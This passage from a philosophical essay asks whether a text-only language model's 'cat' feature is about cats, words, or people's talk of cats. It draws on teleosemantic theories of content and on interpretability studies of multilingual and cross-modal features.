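A text-only model is in some ways like Broomhilda, because all of its practice is on something other than cats. If the dependence can run through history, it again seems to go both ways, since cats could affect the feature only through writing, and most of that writing would not exist without cats. *Mouse* is the natural answer for Broomhilda because she knows that mice work in the potion and shrews do not. She presumably learned this from other people's words, and a model's training text also contains plenty of statements about how cats differ from other things. We cannot tell from the order of causes whether those statements make *cat* the natural answer for the model in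 the same way.

### The first cause

The philosopher Jesse Prinz holds that what a concept is about depends partly on how it was learned. Artiga (2012) explains in *Prinz's Theory of Conceptual Content* that Prinz requires two things for a concept to mean X. Xs must cause the concept in all nearby possible worlds where the person has it, and an X must have been its *incipient cause*, the thing that first gave rise to it. The second requirement is meant to exclude look-alikes. If water gave rise to someone's water concept, the concept is about water, even if some other clear liquid could also trigger it.

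But a first cause has its own causal chain. The first monarch butterfly that someone sees also produces their first retinal image of a monarch. To choose between the two, Prinz also asks whether monarchs would still cause the concept if their appearance changed. If they would, the concept is about a kind of thing; otherwise, it is about things with a certain appearance. The renaming case applies this test to the cat feature. The stored model fails it for the word "cat", while the retrained one seems to pass.

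Artiga objects that the test gets the explanation backwards, since monarchs would go on causing the concept because it already means *monarch*. Artiga also points out that comparing possible worlds requires a way to identify the same concept in each, and that identifying it by its content would be circular. The same problem arises for the retrained model, which starts from new random weights, so someone has to decide which of its features corresponds to the old cat feature. If we choose the one that is active on mips on the grounds that it is about cats, we have assumed the answer.

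Taken literally, the incipient cause of a feature in a text-only model is a passage of text. We could trace that passage back to whatever its writer had encountered, but this might be a cat, a fox in the garden or a cartoon. Which passage comes first depends on the order of the training data, so two models trained on the same text in different orders could behave almost identically and still have cat features about different things.

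Artiga's example of a caiman suggests that a first cause should not have this much influence on a concept's content anyway. Suppose a caiman first caused someone to form a concept, which they have applied to crocodiles ever since. Prinz's theory implies that every later use is a mistake, but it is more natural to say that the concept came to mean *crocodile*. Features also form gradually, through many small changes to the weights, so there may be no moment when the cat feature first exists. The large body of later text seems a better guide to the feature's content than one early passage, but the same causal chain leads from cats to that text.

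### Neander's rule and the potassium insect

Karen Neander's proposal favours the farther end of the causal chain. On her account, an effect carries information about its cause, but not the reverse. (Mutual information, by contrast, is the same in both directions.) A worm-shaped image on a toad's retina therefore carries information about the worm, but not vice versa. Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, summarises the resulting rule as follows: if the nearer candidate carries information about the farther one and not the reverse, the farther one is the content.

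On its own this rule would go too far, because the worm is in turn an effect of its parents. Neander (2017), in *A Mark of the Mental*, therefore combines information with biological function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the full analysis. A sensory state has the content C, rather than some nearer item, if:

1. natural selection favoured the system for producing the state in response to C; and
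2. if selection also favoured responses to the nearer item, this was because they were a means of responding to C, and not vice versa.

Toads respond to patterns of light as a means of responding to worms, not the other way around.

Collier (2018), in *Seeing Past Causes*, grants that the rule works but finds it a bit ad hoc, and asks what reason there is to accept it apart from saving Neander's theory. I think one could reply on Neander's behalf that worms feed toads and light does not, which gives some independent reason to accept the rule. For the cat feature, the rule clearly picks cats over text, since text carries information about cats but not vice versa. But that helps only if training favoured the feature for responding to cats, and Neander's theory covers sensory states shaped by evolution, not features shaped by predicting text.

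The philosopher Peter Schulte argues that the rule can pick out too distant a cause even in perception. In his imagined example, an insect turns red whenever it eats potassium. Toads snap at these insects only when they are red, and evolution favoured this habit because toads need potassium. The red colour carries information about the potassium, and not the reverse, so under the rule the toad's state should mean that a potassium-rich snack is present. But Neander wants perceptual states to represent visible properties, not hidden ones.

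In ordinary cases, Neander can exclude hidden properties because the toad's visual system is not sensitive to them. For example, a worm's food value does not make it long and thin. Potassium, however, causes the insect's colour and so affects the toad's response. Neander might reply that the toad would also snap at a red insect without potassium. But it would snap at the right pattern of light without any insect, so the same reasoning would imply that the toad's response is about the pattern of light on its retina rather than the insect.

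Garson thinks the example is not a distality problem. The state is about the insect on either reading, and the dispute is over whether it represents the insect as red or as rich in potassium. That seems right about the insect, but in text the farther cause can be a separate thing. Suppose a feature is active on news reports of smoke. Fires cause the smoke, and knowing about a fire helps predict what the report will mention next, such as fire engines. If training favoured the feature for responding to fires as well as to smoke, the feature would be about fire under Neander's rule.

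Schulte proposes preferring the more immediate of two equally natural candidates, which would give red for the toad and smoke for the news feature. This rule would select the retina or the report if nothing had already excluded them. In *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, Schulte (2022) defends a way to exclude them that relies on perceptual systems producing the same state from widely varying inputs.

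## Many different inputs, one internal state

If many different inputs produce the same state, it seems arbitrary to say that the state is about any one of them. The inputs have their source in common, so perhaps the state is about that source. Dretske made a similar argument in 1986, after giving up the idea that information alone fixes content.

### From one route to any number

Dretske began with a creature that has only one way of detecting something. Certain ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that steer them down to sediment with almost no oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their deaths. This looks like a mistake about where the oxygen is, but one could also say that the magnets are there to indicate the local magnetic field, and that they did so correctly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, evolution doesn't settle which reading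 is right, because the bacteria detect the sediment *by* detecting the field, so selection for one was also selection for the other.

Garson imagines a kangaroo rat that can detect rattlesnakes by sight or by sound, and either is enough to produce the same internal state. If the state were about the snake's look, it would be wrong whenever the rat only heard the snake. The same problem arises for the rattle when the rat only sees the snake. Nothing favours the look over the rattle, and the snake causes both.

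Dretske anticipated the reply that the state could be about *the look or the rattle*. He answered that if the rat also learns to associate a new cue with snakes, such as a smell, this list will leave out one of the state's triggers. Any longer finite list will also become incomplete once the rat learns another cue, while "snake" will still correctly describe what the state is about.

One could still say that the content is a list of cues that grows as the rat learns. Garson thinks Dretske's way of putting the point invites this reply, and proposes instead that the rat's mechanism has the function of responding to whatever cues learning recruits, rather than to one particular list. The list is then never the content, even at a single moment. This is an improvement, but "whatever cues learning recruits" still describes causes nearer than the snake. A defender of distal content has to add that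 these cues belong together only because snakes produce them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia also reports that if definite content requires open-ended learning, the senses an animal is born with seem to have no definite content. By 1988 Dretske appears to have dropped learning as a general requirement.

### Constancy in perception

The philosopher Tyler Burge gives a similar role to *constancy mechanisms*, which need no learning. Adams and Maher's *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception* describes a constancy mechanism as a capacity to respond to varying nearby input with a single type of response that tracks a single type of distant cause. For example, someone who walks around a square table receives a series of different retinal images but sees one table with one shape. A table of another shape could have produced any one of those images, and a table that kept changing shape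 could have produced the whole series. The mechanism automatically discounts unlikely causes, such as the table that keeps changing shape, without any reasoning by the perceiver.

Burge holds that such mechanisms are both necessary and sufficient for perceptual representation. Adams and Maher deny that they are sufficient. They argue that if an ordinary sensory response represents nothing, producing the same response to more varied input does not make it a representation. On their view, a feature could respond to text about cats however it is worded and still not represent cats, accurately or inaccurately.

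In *Perceptual representations* (2015), Schulte combined Burge's idea with a theory based on biological function, and in 2018 he applied the combination to the distality problem. His example, quoted in Balthazar's *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, is a toad looking at an object one centimetre high. The retinal image is 2 degrees high when the object is far away and 32 degrees high when it is close, but the toad's prey-detecting cells respond the same way. The object is present every time but no single retinal pattern is, so Schulte counts the object as the state's *normal cause*, meaning the type of cause that was at work when evolution favoured the mechanism.

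Schulte adds two conditions. Under the *naturalness* condition, a state represents its least disjunctive normal cause, so it represents *a small, long object* rather than a list such as *this retinal pattern or that one or that one*. Under the *immediacy* condition, which is the rule from the potassium case, the state represents the nearest cause when several are equally natural.

### Garson's objections and Schulte's reply

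Garson first objects that Schulte narrows Dretske's argument without giving a reason. The argument needs only a mechanism that maps many inputs to one state. Constancy mechanisms do this, but the usual examples stay within one sense, whereas the rat combines sight and sound. Garson compares Schulte to someone who takes an argument that knowledge requires true belief and uses exactly the same grounds to conclude that it requires *justified* true belief, without giving a reason for adding "justified". Garson anticipates the reply that Schulte only meant to explain sensory perception. He answers that, other things being equal, the more general theory is better because it shows what the different cases have in common.

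Garson next criticizes the naturalness condition. He agrees that it gives the right answers but thinks Schulte added it only for that purpose. He argues that Dretske doesn't need an extra rule to exclude lists, because some animals do keep learning new cues. Garson recommends keeping Dretske's solution and using it within Neander's theory of functions.

In his 2022 reply, Schulte argues that these criticisms fail and that Garson's alternative faces two fundamental difficulties, which he calls the empirical problem and the problem of changing response functions. The first could arise because Dretske's solution helps only creatures that learn new cues for the same state, and many perceptual systems may not. The second could arise because, if learning a cue gives a mechanism a new function, its function at any given time may cover only the cues learned so far, which brings back the growing list.

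Garson's more general version is easier to apply to language models than Schulte's, which is about sensory states, because a text-only model arguably has no senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a way of extending Schulte's version to non-sensory representations, but it assumes that these presuppose sensory ones. Under that extension, a text-only model would represent nothing unless reading tokens counts as a sense.

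### The brightest patch

Balthazar's objection applies to both versions, because he questions whether the object is the nearest thing that varied inputs have in common. He asks how a constancy mechanism works.

Imagine a scene containing only two surfaces. Surface A is white and reflects all the light that falls on it, and surface B is grey and reflects half. The light reaching the eye from each is the illumination multiplied by the fraction reflected:

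| Situation | Light on A | Light on B | Light reaching the eye from A | Light reaching the eye from B | Which looks white? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 | A |
| Dim | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | A |
| Uneven | 3 | 9 | 3 | 4.5 | B |

The amount of light from A changes between the first two rows, but A still looks white. One early theory is that this happens because the visual system treats the brightest patch in view as white. This rule works when the lighting is even and something white is in view, but it produces an illusion in the third row.

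So whenever this system correctly sees white, both a white surface and a patch of light brighter than the rest are present. The patch is nearer to the system, and it meets Schulte's condition of being there every time. Real visual systems use more complicated patterns, but Balthazar argues that the leading models of colour constancy also rely on a feature of the incoming light that stays the same when the colour does.

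The naturalness condition might still favour the surface, since whiteness seems simpler than "brighter than the rest", which is a relation. Balthazar doubts that relations are less natural, because philosophers often treat distance as a perfectly natural relation. He also argues that colour itself involves relations. In many coloured materials, an electron absorbs light only if the light's energy matches the gap between two of the electron's possible energy levels. One could instead appeal to the surface's overall disposition to reflect light, but this may be as disjunctive as the lists Schulte wants to exclude, because very different physical structures can produce the same disposition. If both candidates are equally natural, immediacy favours the patch of light.

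Balthazar points out that a capacity for constancy helps fix a state's content only if the system used that capacity while selection was shaping the state. If toads had only ever seen prey at one distance, the same retinal pattern would have been present every time. Pretraining text is varied enough to avoid this problem, since writers mention cats in many different ways.

### Two shared sources

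A cat feature might respond to "cat", "gato", "Katze" and "the Siamese is purring again". Researchers have measured how far real features respond across languages. The cat feature is not about the English word, for the same reason that the rat's state is not about the rattle. The list of triggers is also open-ended, at least during training, when the feature can come to respond to a new name for cats.

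This is a real result, because it removes one of the four candidates. But it doesn't get as far as cats. The sight and sound of a rattlesnake have nothing obvious in common nearer than the snake. The English and Spanish sentences do have something in common nearer than the cat, which is that someone was thinking about cats when they wrote them. (A photograph gives a multimodal model a second route, one that doesn't depend on anyone describing the animal.)

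Applied to text, Schulte's conditions would probably imply that the feature is about the writer's thought of cats rather than the cats themselves. Thinking about cats is a legitimate psychological kind, no more disjunctive than the animals are. If the two are equally natural, immediacy favours the thought, because it is causally closer to the feature.

Constancy across wordings can't show by itself that a feature's content lies beyond human thought. A defender of distal content could reply that people's thoughts about cats are as varied as their sentences. A vet worries about a kidney, a child wants a kitten, and a gardener is annoyed about the flowerbed. On this view, these thoughts are all about cats because of their connection with cats, so only the animals themselves unify them. But thoughts about dragons are just as varied and come in just as many languages. A dragon feature could pass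 every test of constancy that a cat feature passes, and its shared source would have to be something people think or say, because there are no dragons.

Balthazar's objection suggests that features might represent something even closer to the text, namely statistics about which words occur together. "Gato" appears near the Spanish words for fur, kittens and vets, much as "cat" appears near the English ones. That pattern of relations could stay constant while the words change, just as the brightest patch in a scene stays the brightest when the light dims. Someone who holds this view can therefore accept everything the cross-language evidence shows.

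### Five reports of one cat

Whether human thought counts as one source or many depends on how people came to think what they do. The philosopher Dan Lloyd's theory of representation, which is built around unreliable channels, helps to show why. *Lloyd's Dialectical Theory of Representation* (Aizawa, 1994) explains that, on this theory, a representing state must depend on at least two channels at once, through something like a majority vote. The channels must share a cause, and the state represents whichever single shared cause is most probable given the state. Channels that misfire independently seldom misfire together, so when they agree, the shared cause is probably there.

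Suppose that five neighbours separately look into a garden each night and write down whether there was a cat. Each is wrong 10% of the time, whether or not there was one, and a cat comes on half the nights. A model reads all five reports, and one of its features is active when at least three of them mention a cat. The feature matches the fact whenever three, four or five reports are right:

$$\binom{5}{3}(0.9)^3(0.1)^2+\binom{5}{4}(0.9)^4(0.1)+(0.9)^5=0.0729+0.3281+0.5905\approx 0.991$$

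To see how often the feature matches one particular report, take the nights when that report is right and the nights when it is wrong. When it is right, the feature agrees if at least two of the other four are right, which has a probability of 0.9963. When it is wrong, the feature agrees only if at least two of the others are wrong as well, which has a probability of 0.0523. Altogether,

$$0.9\times 0.9963+0.1\times 0.0523\approx 0.902$$

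So the feature matches the cat on 99.1% of nights and any single report on 90.2%. It shares 0.93 bits of information with the cat and 0.54 with a single report. In a chain with one link after another, the feature matched the nearest link best, but here it matches the cat better than any single report, even though the cat is the farther cause.

Aizawa objects that a nearer shared cause can always spoil this result. Lloyd illustrates the theory with a simple creature that moves when two light detectors fire together, and says that its state represents the light source. But the light must first reach the detectors, so the travelling light is at least as probable given the state as the source is. Aizawa also considers a person who can hear with only one ear. Many nerve cells serve as channels carrying the sound to the brain, but the nearest cause they all share is the vibrating eardrum. The theory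 would then imply that this person, when listening to a trumpet, represents an eardrum.

The five neighbours have no eardrum in common, because each of them looked. Now suppose that none of them did. They all rely on one account that is going around the street, which is wrong on 10% of nights, and each of them independently garbles it 10% of the time. The sum is the same as before, with the shared belief in place of the fact, so the feature matches the belief 99.1% of the time. It matches the fact when the belief is true and the feature follows it, or when the belief is false and the feature departs from it:

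$$0.9\times 0.9914+0.1\times 0.0086\approx 0.893$$

| What the feature might match | Neighbours look separately | Neighbours share a belief |
|---|---|---|
| Whether there was a cat | 99.1% | 89.3% |
| What the neighbours jointly believe | no single belief | 99.1% |
| Any one report | 90.2% | 90.2% |
| What most of the reports say | 100% | 100% |

The fact now predicts the feature slightly less well than a single report does. On nights when the shared belief is false, the feature matches the belief 99.1% of the time. Adding more reports doesn't help when the neighbours all repeat the same account. Even with a thousand of them, the feature would still be wrong about the cat on about one night in ten, whereas it would almost never be wrong if they had each looked for themselves.

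Neighbours can also make the same mistake independently. If a fox crosses the garden at dusk, all five may see it for themselves and write "cat". Their reports then have something else in common that is nearer than a cat: an animal that looks like one.

Real text mixes reports from writers who have a cat on their lap with claims from writers repeating something they read. When many people have checked for themselves, agreement among their reports reflects the animals rather than any one person's opinion. But if a mistake has spread by copying, a feature that follows the majority will follow the mistake. Experiments can deliberately create such conflicts between the majority and the facts to test which one a model follows.

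In both versions of the story, the five reports together *screen off* the cat, meaning that once the reports are known, the cat adds no information about the feature. Of the 32 possible combinations of reports, 16 activate the feature. The textual alternative can be described as a disjunction of these 16 combinations, which would fail Schulte's naturalness condition, or simply as "most of the reports mention a cat". Like the brightest patch, this second description picks out a simple relation among the inputs that is present whenever the feature is active and is nearer to the feature than the cat is.

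## Features shared across languages, wordings and images

To find out which source keeps a cat feature steady, researchers need inputs where some candidates are present and others are absent. The table lists five such inputs and whether a feature that works well should be active on each.

| Input | If about cats | If about cat images | If about the word "cat" | If about talk of cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
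| "El gato duerme" (Spanish for "the cat is asleep") | yes | no | no | yes |
| "The whiskered pet that chases mice is asleep" | yes | no | no | yes |
| "'Cat' has three letters" | no | no | yes | no |
| "Cat lovers filled the hall" | weakly | no | yes | yes |
| A photograph of a cat | yes | yes | no | no |

"Talk of cats" here covers what people say, think and feel about cats, so it includes a remark about cat lovers. A feature about the animals should respond less to that remark, which is mainly about people. As the first two rows show, translations and paraphrases can't distinguish a feature about cats from one about talk of cats. The remark about cat lovers and the photograph could, but most experiments have varied the language instead.

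### One bridge in several languages

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of whether features are shared across languages, using Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained sparse autoencoders on activations from the model's middle layer, and the largest autoencoder had about 34 million features. One feature responded most strongly to references to the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers took the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and removed any English in brackets. In all six languages, the bridge feature had a higher average activation than any other.

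Some of these sentences are stricter tests than others. The Chinese, Russian and Vietnamese ones translate the bridge's name, while the Greek one spells out the sounds of "Golden Gate" in Greek letters, and the Japanese and Korean ones do both. All six name the bridge, so they don't show how the feature responds to a description without the name. Templeton and colleagues call this a basic check. They had no rigorous way to measure how reliably a feature responds when its supposed subject comes up, partly because it is hard to collect an unbiased sample of text on a subject.

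The researchers could more easily measure whether the text was about the Golden Gate Bridge whenever the feature was active. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, scored about 1,000 activations from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations matched the bridge well, but some weaker ones came from text about other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the time the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Both findings can be true if weak activations greatly outnumber strong ones.

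How often the feature misrepresents therefore depends on the activation threshold. If the feature is about the bridge, it is wrong most of the time when every activation above zero counts, but nearly always right when only strong activations count. Strong activations affect the model's output most, which Templeton and colleagues give as a reason to prefer them. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its highest observed value, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

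*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes how these triggers and effects lead researchers to hypothesize that the feature corresponds to a concept of the bridge. That seems reasonable, but a feature about what people say of the bridge could have the same triggers and effects.

### From antonyms to grammar

A feature could respond to several languages without the model using it in all of them. Researchers at Anthropic therefore traced how a later model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They found one group of features for opposites, one for smallness and one for the language of the prompt. Together these activate features for largeness, and the model then gives the word for "large" in the prompt's language.

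The researchers changed each group separately. When they replaced the features for opposites with synonym features from an English prompt, the model answered French questions with a French synonym and Chinese questions with a Chinese one. When they replaced the features for smallness with heat features, also from an English prompt, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in the language of the question. Replacing the language features changed the language of the answer but kept its meaning. The synonym swap needed unnaturally strong activations, though. The researchers used six times the usual level, and the answer changed at around four times.

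The sharing was also incomplete. Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 affected the answer enough to appear in the simplified circuit for each language.

To measure sharing more broadly, the researchers compared paragraphs on many topics with their French and Chinese translations. They counted the features that were active somewhere in both versions and divided by the number active in either. This proportion was higher in the middle layers than in the first and last layers. It was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model, and the gain was especially clear between languages with different scripts, such as English and Chinese. The comparison covers only two models, but it suggests that larger models depend less on how a word is written.

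*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeats the antonym study on another company's model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using single neurons instead of autoencoder features. It uses 54 prompts for the opposites of six words in nine languages. Tens of neurons tracked the meaning of the word or the scale it belongs to, such as temperature. One neuron perfectly separated the "hot" prompts from the others. But hundreds of neurons tracked the language, and no neuron represented "opposite" across all the prompts.

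With only nine prompts per word, a neuron can also separate them for reasons that have little to do with meaning. One neuron that picked out the "cold" prompts perfectly has an automatically generated label describing tokens that come before lists. So the study supports the claim that some parts of a model respond to a meaning across languages, but perfect separation on this test is weak evidence that any one neuron does.

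In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied Llama-3-8B, trained mostly on English text, and Aya-23-8B, built for 23 languages. For each grammatical property in each language, they trained a probe on the activations and listed the 32 autoencoder features that most influenced the probe. The lists for a given property overlapped by up to 50% across languages, again counting shared features as a fraction of all those on either list. At 50%, two languages share about 21 of their 32 features.

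The probes relied on these shared features. When Brinkmann and colleagues switched off every feature listed for at least two languages, the accuracy of the Llama-3 probes fell to 61% on average, close to chance. Switching off only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it almost as much, to 64%. Zhang, Yu and colleagues also found evidence of shared circuits when they compared how models handle English and Chinese grammar.

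One of Brinkmann and colleagues' features was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. The gender of nouns for people and some animals often follows sex, but otherwise gender is a property of words rather than of the things they name. For example, the French word *table* is feminine and the German word *Tisch* is masculine, though both mean "table". A feature can therefore work across 15 languages and still be about language, so a cat feature that responds to "gato" and "Katze" need not be about anything outside language.

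### Is the shared feature an English word?

The model may translate "gato" into English internally, in which case the feature could be about the English word. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) used a method called the *logit lens* to test this idea on three sizes of Llama-2, a family of models whose training text was 89.7% English. The last step of a language model turns its final activations into a probability for each possible next token. The logit lens applies this step to an earlier layer, as if the computation had ended there.

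In one task, the model had to translate the French word "fleur" into Chinese. The first half of the layers gave no sensible word. Then the English word "flower" became likely, although neither the question nor the answer was in English, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the end. In the largest model, with 80 layers, English led from layers 41 to 70 and Chinese led from layer 71 onwards.

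Wendler and colleagues suggest that the model works with concepts that lie closer to English words than to words in other languages, because it has seen so much English. They don't conclude that it thinks in English. Most of what the middle-layer activations contained had little to do with any particular next token, so the logit lens missed it. The logit lens can only give tokens from the model's vocabulary, and the nearest token to a state may not be what the state is about.

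Results from models trained on other languages support this reading. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested Llama-2, Llama-3, Baichuan-2, whose main training language was Chinese, and BLOOM, which was trained on a more balanced mix of languages, on 5,260 English sentences and their professional Chinese translations. In each model, a sentence and its translation produced more similar activations than two unrelated sentences did, especially in the middle layers.

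The logit lens gave different results for models trained on different mixtures of text. The Llama models leaned towards English when given Chinese text, while Baichuan-2 leaned towards Chinese when given English text. BLOOM leaned towards neither, and its nearest tokens were often symbols with no clear meaning. BLOOM's activations for translations of the same text were still similar, so a model can share states between languages without passing through the words of a dominant one. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reaches the same conclusion from models retrained on different mixtures of languages, which formed shared representations even when the training text had no English or no dominant language.

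The shared states also affect what models write. Wu and colleagues took the difference between Llama-3's activations for "Good" and "Bad" and added it to the model's activations as it continued Spanish and Chinese texts. This changed the tone about as well as the same difference computed from Spanish or Chinese words. If the model represented goodness separately in each language, the English words should have worked less well.

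*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a 2026 overview, describes earlier findings on an English "pivot" as conflicting. It favours the view that the middle layers are largely neutral between languages and that a small set of features in the last layers selects the language of the answer.

A bias towards English could affect what a feature is about. Suppose that some language uses one everyday word for cats and civets. A cat feature shaped mostly by English might be active only on some uses of that word, as if its speakers distinguished the two animals the way English speakers do. But this is another case of the disjunction problem, and the feature would still be about animals rather than the word.

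### What stays tied to one language

Gemma-2-2B, the model with the Neuronpedia cat feature, only partly shares its processing between languages. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces the circuits the model uses for individual prompts. The model used similar components for prompts in different languages, but the signals between those components differed enough that the circuits grouped by language. The circuits also differed more between less closely related languages, although this comparison covers only six language pairs.

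Finding the same components at work in two languages is weaker evidence than finding the same feature, because one component can carry many features. If the same component handles "cat" and "gato" but receives a different signal for each, the model has no shared cat feature.

Some features should differ between languages, because languages differ in what they express. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) addresses such features. Even a shared feature, such as one that responds to cats in two languages, may not give the model access to the same knowledge about cats in both. Sun, Huang and colleagues point out in *Bridging the Language Gap* that a model can answer an English question that combines several facts but fail the same question in another language. The model might lack the facts in that language, or it might have them but be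 unable to retrieve them.

The way software splits a script into tokens may also matter. In Wendler and colleagues' experiments, every Chinese word was a single token, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian. When the task was to repeat a word, the Chinese answer appeared as early as its English equivalent, while in the other languages English came first. The researchers suspect that a model relies less on English as an intermediate step when a word has its own token. Spelling can matter less, though, since Claude 3.5 Haiku has a feature for "green" that is also active on misspellings of the word.

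### Leaving the word out

Wendler and colleagues also used descriptions with the key word removed, such as one of a thing that "is often given as a gift and can be found in gardens". They tested 139 Chinese words, and the middle layers again gave the English equivalent before the Chinese answer appeared. This test is close to the description of the whiskered pet, except that Llama-2 was about to write the missing word. A state that prepared the word "flower" would have given the same result as a state about the flowers in the description. A better test would measure a cat feature on a description that gives the model no reason to name the animal.

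The similarity between sentences could also come from shared words. Wu and colleagues tested this by comparing sentences with a formal notation for their meaning. For "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake", the notation records who sold what to whom. They then swapped the names, so the notation contained the same words but had Evelyn selling to Eleanor. Across 2,233 sentences, the activations for the sentences were closer to those for the correct notation than to those for the swapped one, though BLOOM did little better than chance. In the models that passed, the shared states depended on how the words were combined as well as which words were present.

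Text can also depict something without naming it, as in ASCII art, which builds pictures from keyboard characters, and SVG, which describes pictures as code for shapes and their positions. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports preliminary work on both. The researchers removed every comment that could have identified a drawing or its parts. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, one feature was active on descriptions of eyes in several languages, on an "@" used as an eye in an ASCII face, and on the circle used as an eye in an SVG face. They found similar features for mouths and ears, and for whole dogs and cats, in models up to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

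The eye feature responded to these marks only in some contexts. An "@" on its own had no effect, and a circle activated the feature only after another circle had established the face. In a drawing of a dog made by a person, the code for the nose came before the code for the eyes, and no nose feature responded until the researchers moved the nose code after the eye code. When they moved the curves that formed another dog's mouth away from its eyes, the mouth feature became most active on the dog's red collar.

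If that feature is about mouths, its response to the collar was a mistake, like the gardener's fox, but if it is about mouth-like shapes that come after eyes, the response was correct. The test rules out the word "mouth" as the explanation, since the word appeared nowhere in the code, but it doesn't rule out people's ideas about mouths, because whoever draws a face arranges the shapes so that others will recognise them.

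Anthropic also strengthened a feature that normally makes the word "cat" more likely to come next. While the model was drawing a smiley face in SVG, this added ears, whiskers and a muzzle. That would make sense if the feature were about cats, or about what people think cats look like, but not if it only promoted the word "cat".

The bridge feature was also active on pictures of the bridge, although Templeton and colleagues had trained the autoencoder only on activations from text. This is the clearest evidence against the feature being about the word, and it is also evidence against its being about talk of the bridge. But the model accepts images, so the result doesn't show that text alone can connect a feature with how something looks. A model that has learned from captioned pictures might also respond to a photograph because of what people write about such pictures. That possibility depends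 on how developers train on text and images together.

Wu and colleagues found a looser connection in other models that accept images. In a test with 1,000 captioned photographs, a photograph's activations were closer to those for its own caption than to those for another. They also gave a model called LLaVA plain patches of red, green, blue or black. In some middle layers, the nearest token was the name of the right colour only a little over 20% of the time, though this is far more often than expected by chance from a whole vocabulary.

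With another model, Chameleon, the researchers used images containing two colours. They replaced the activations for one colour with those for the name of a third, then asked the model about the colours. The model often gave the new colour for the place where they had inserted it. If the change had only made the model more likely to write that word, it should have affected the answers about both colours.

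### The three-letter word and the cat lovers

The best available comparison for a sentence about the word "cat" comes from features for computer code. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that was active when a program in any of three languages contained the misspelled variable name "rihgt", but not when the same misspelling appeared in directions to turn right. It was also active on errors that involve no misspelling, such as dividing by zero. So the feature responded to errors in the code rather than to the string of letters.

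Another feature was active on the name "bar" when the program defined "bar" as a function that adds numbers, and inactive when "bar" multiplied them. It was also active when "bar" added numbers by calling another function. Both features show that a model can respond differently to the same characters depending on their role in the text.

The same comparison would work for cats. Programmers use the command "cat" to display a file, so a feature about the animals should be active on "the cat is asleep" but inactive on "cat notes.txt" and "'Cat' has three letters". The code features show that a model's features can depend on more than spelling. But a programming error is in the text itself, unlike a cat, so the code features don't show whether the cat feature is about anything outside the text.

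Cat lovers are harder to distinguish from cats, because a topic and the people interested in it tend to appear together. Templeton and colleagues describe a feature that responds to discussions of neuroscience books and courses, which they label as being about the brain sciences rather than brains. They also report a feature that is active both on code with security flaws and on general discussion of such flaws. Similarly, a cat feature could respond mainly to people's interest in cats, or to both the animals and the interest.

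The bridge feature's weak response to nearby landmarks suggests that even a feature about the animals might activate somewhat on "cat lovers filled the hall", so researchers would need to measure how much the activation changes. They could keep the word "cat" and gradually change the subject, from a cat asleep on a chair, to its owner's affection for it, to a club for people who like cats. A feature about the animals should become less active, while a feature about what people say and feel should become more active or stay the same.

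## Structural correspondence as a basis for content

A model's states are also related to one another. Williams notes that even in early language models, "country", "town" and "city" had similar activations, while "income", "payment" and "costs" formed a separate cluster. Some philosophers think that a pattern among internal states can help give them their content if it mirrors a pattern in the world. On this view, the cat feature might be about cats because it is related to the features for lions, dogs and teapots as cats are related to lions, dogs and teapots.

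### Three cities and three vectors

A *structural correspondence* matches internal states with other things so that relations among the states mirror relations among the things. Let $f(v)$ be the thing matched with state $v$. Then $f$ is a structural correspondence between a relation $V$ on the states and a relation $H$ on the things if, for every pair of states,

$$V(v_i,v_j)\iff H\big(f(v_i),f(v_j)\big)$$

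The two relations can be of different kinds. On many weather charts, for example, a redder region is a hotter one.

Suppose that a model has three activation vectors, $a=(0,0)$, $b=(3,4)$ and $c=(8,16)$. (Real ones contain thousands of numbers.) Match $a$ with London, $b$ with Paris and $c$ with Rome:

| Vectors | Distance | Cities | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ and $b$ | 5 | London and Paris | about 340 km |
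| $b$ and $c$ | 13 | Paris and Rome | about 1,100 km |
| $a$ and $c$ | 17.9 | London and Rome | about 1,430 km |

The distances between vectors are not proportional to the distances between cities, but one pair of vectors is closer together than another exactly when the matching pair of cities is. This relation compares pairs, so it has four terms instead of two, but the definition still applies. Swapping London and Paris would break the correspondence, because the longest distance between vectors would then correspond to the 1,100 km from Paris to Rome.

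### Resemblance without contact

A correlation connects a state with a condition over many occasions. A smoke alarm and a doorbell each correlate with something, and a listener can know what either sound means without comparing the two. But an unlabelled dot on a map stands for a particular village because of its position relative to the other dots. Correspondence can also exist without correlation. If a damp patch on a wall happened to have the outline of a coast, a sailor could steer by it, even though it would carry no information about the coast, since it would look the same whatever shape the coast had.

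This makes structural correspondence attractive to anyone who thinks that a text-only model can represent the world. Williams points out that the octopus story is strongest if causal or informational links are the only way to represent something. The octopus has never encountered a coconut, but its internal states could still be related to one another in the same way that coconuts, ropes and catapults are.

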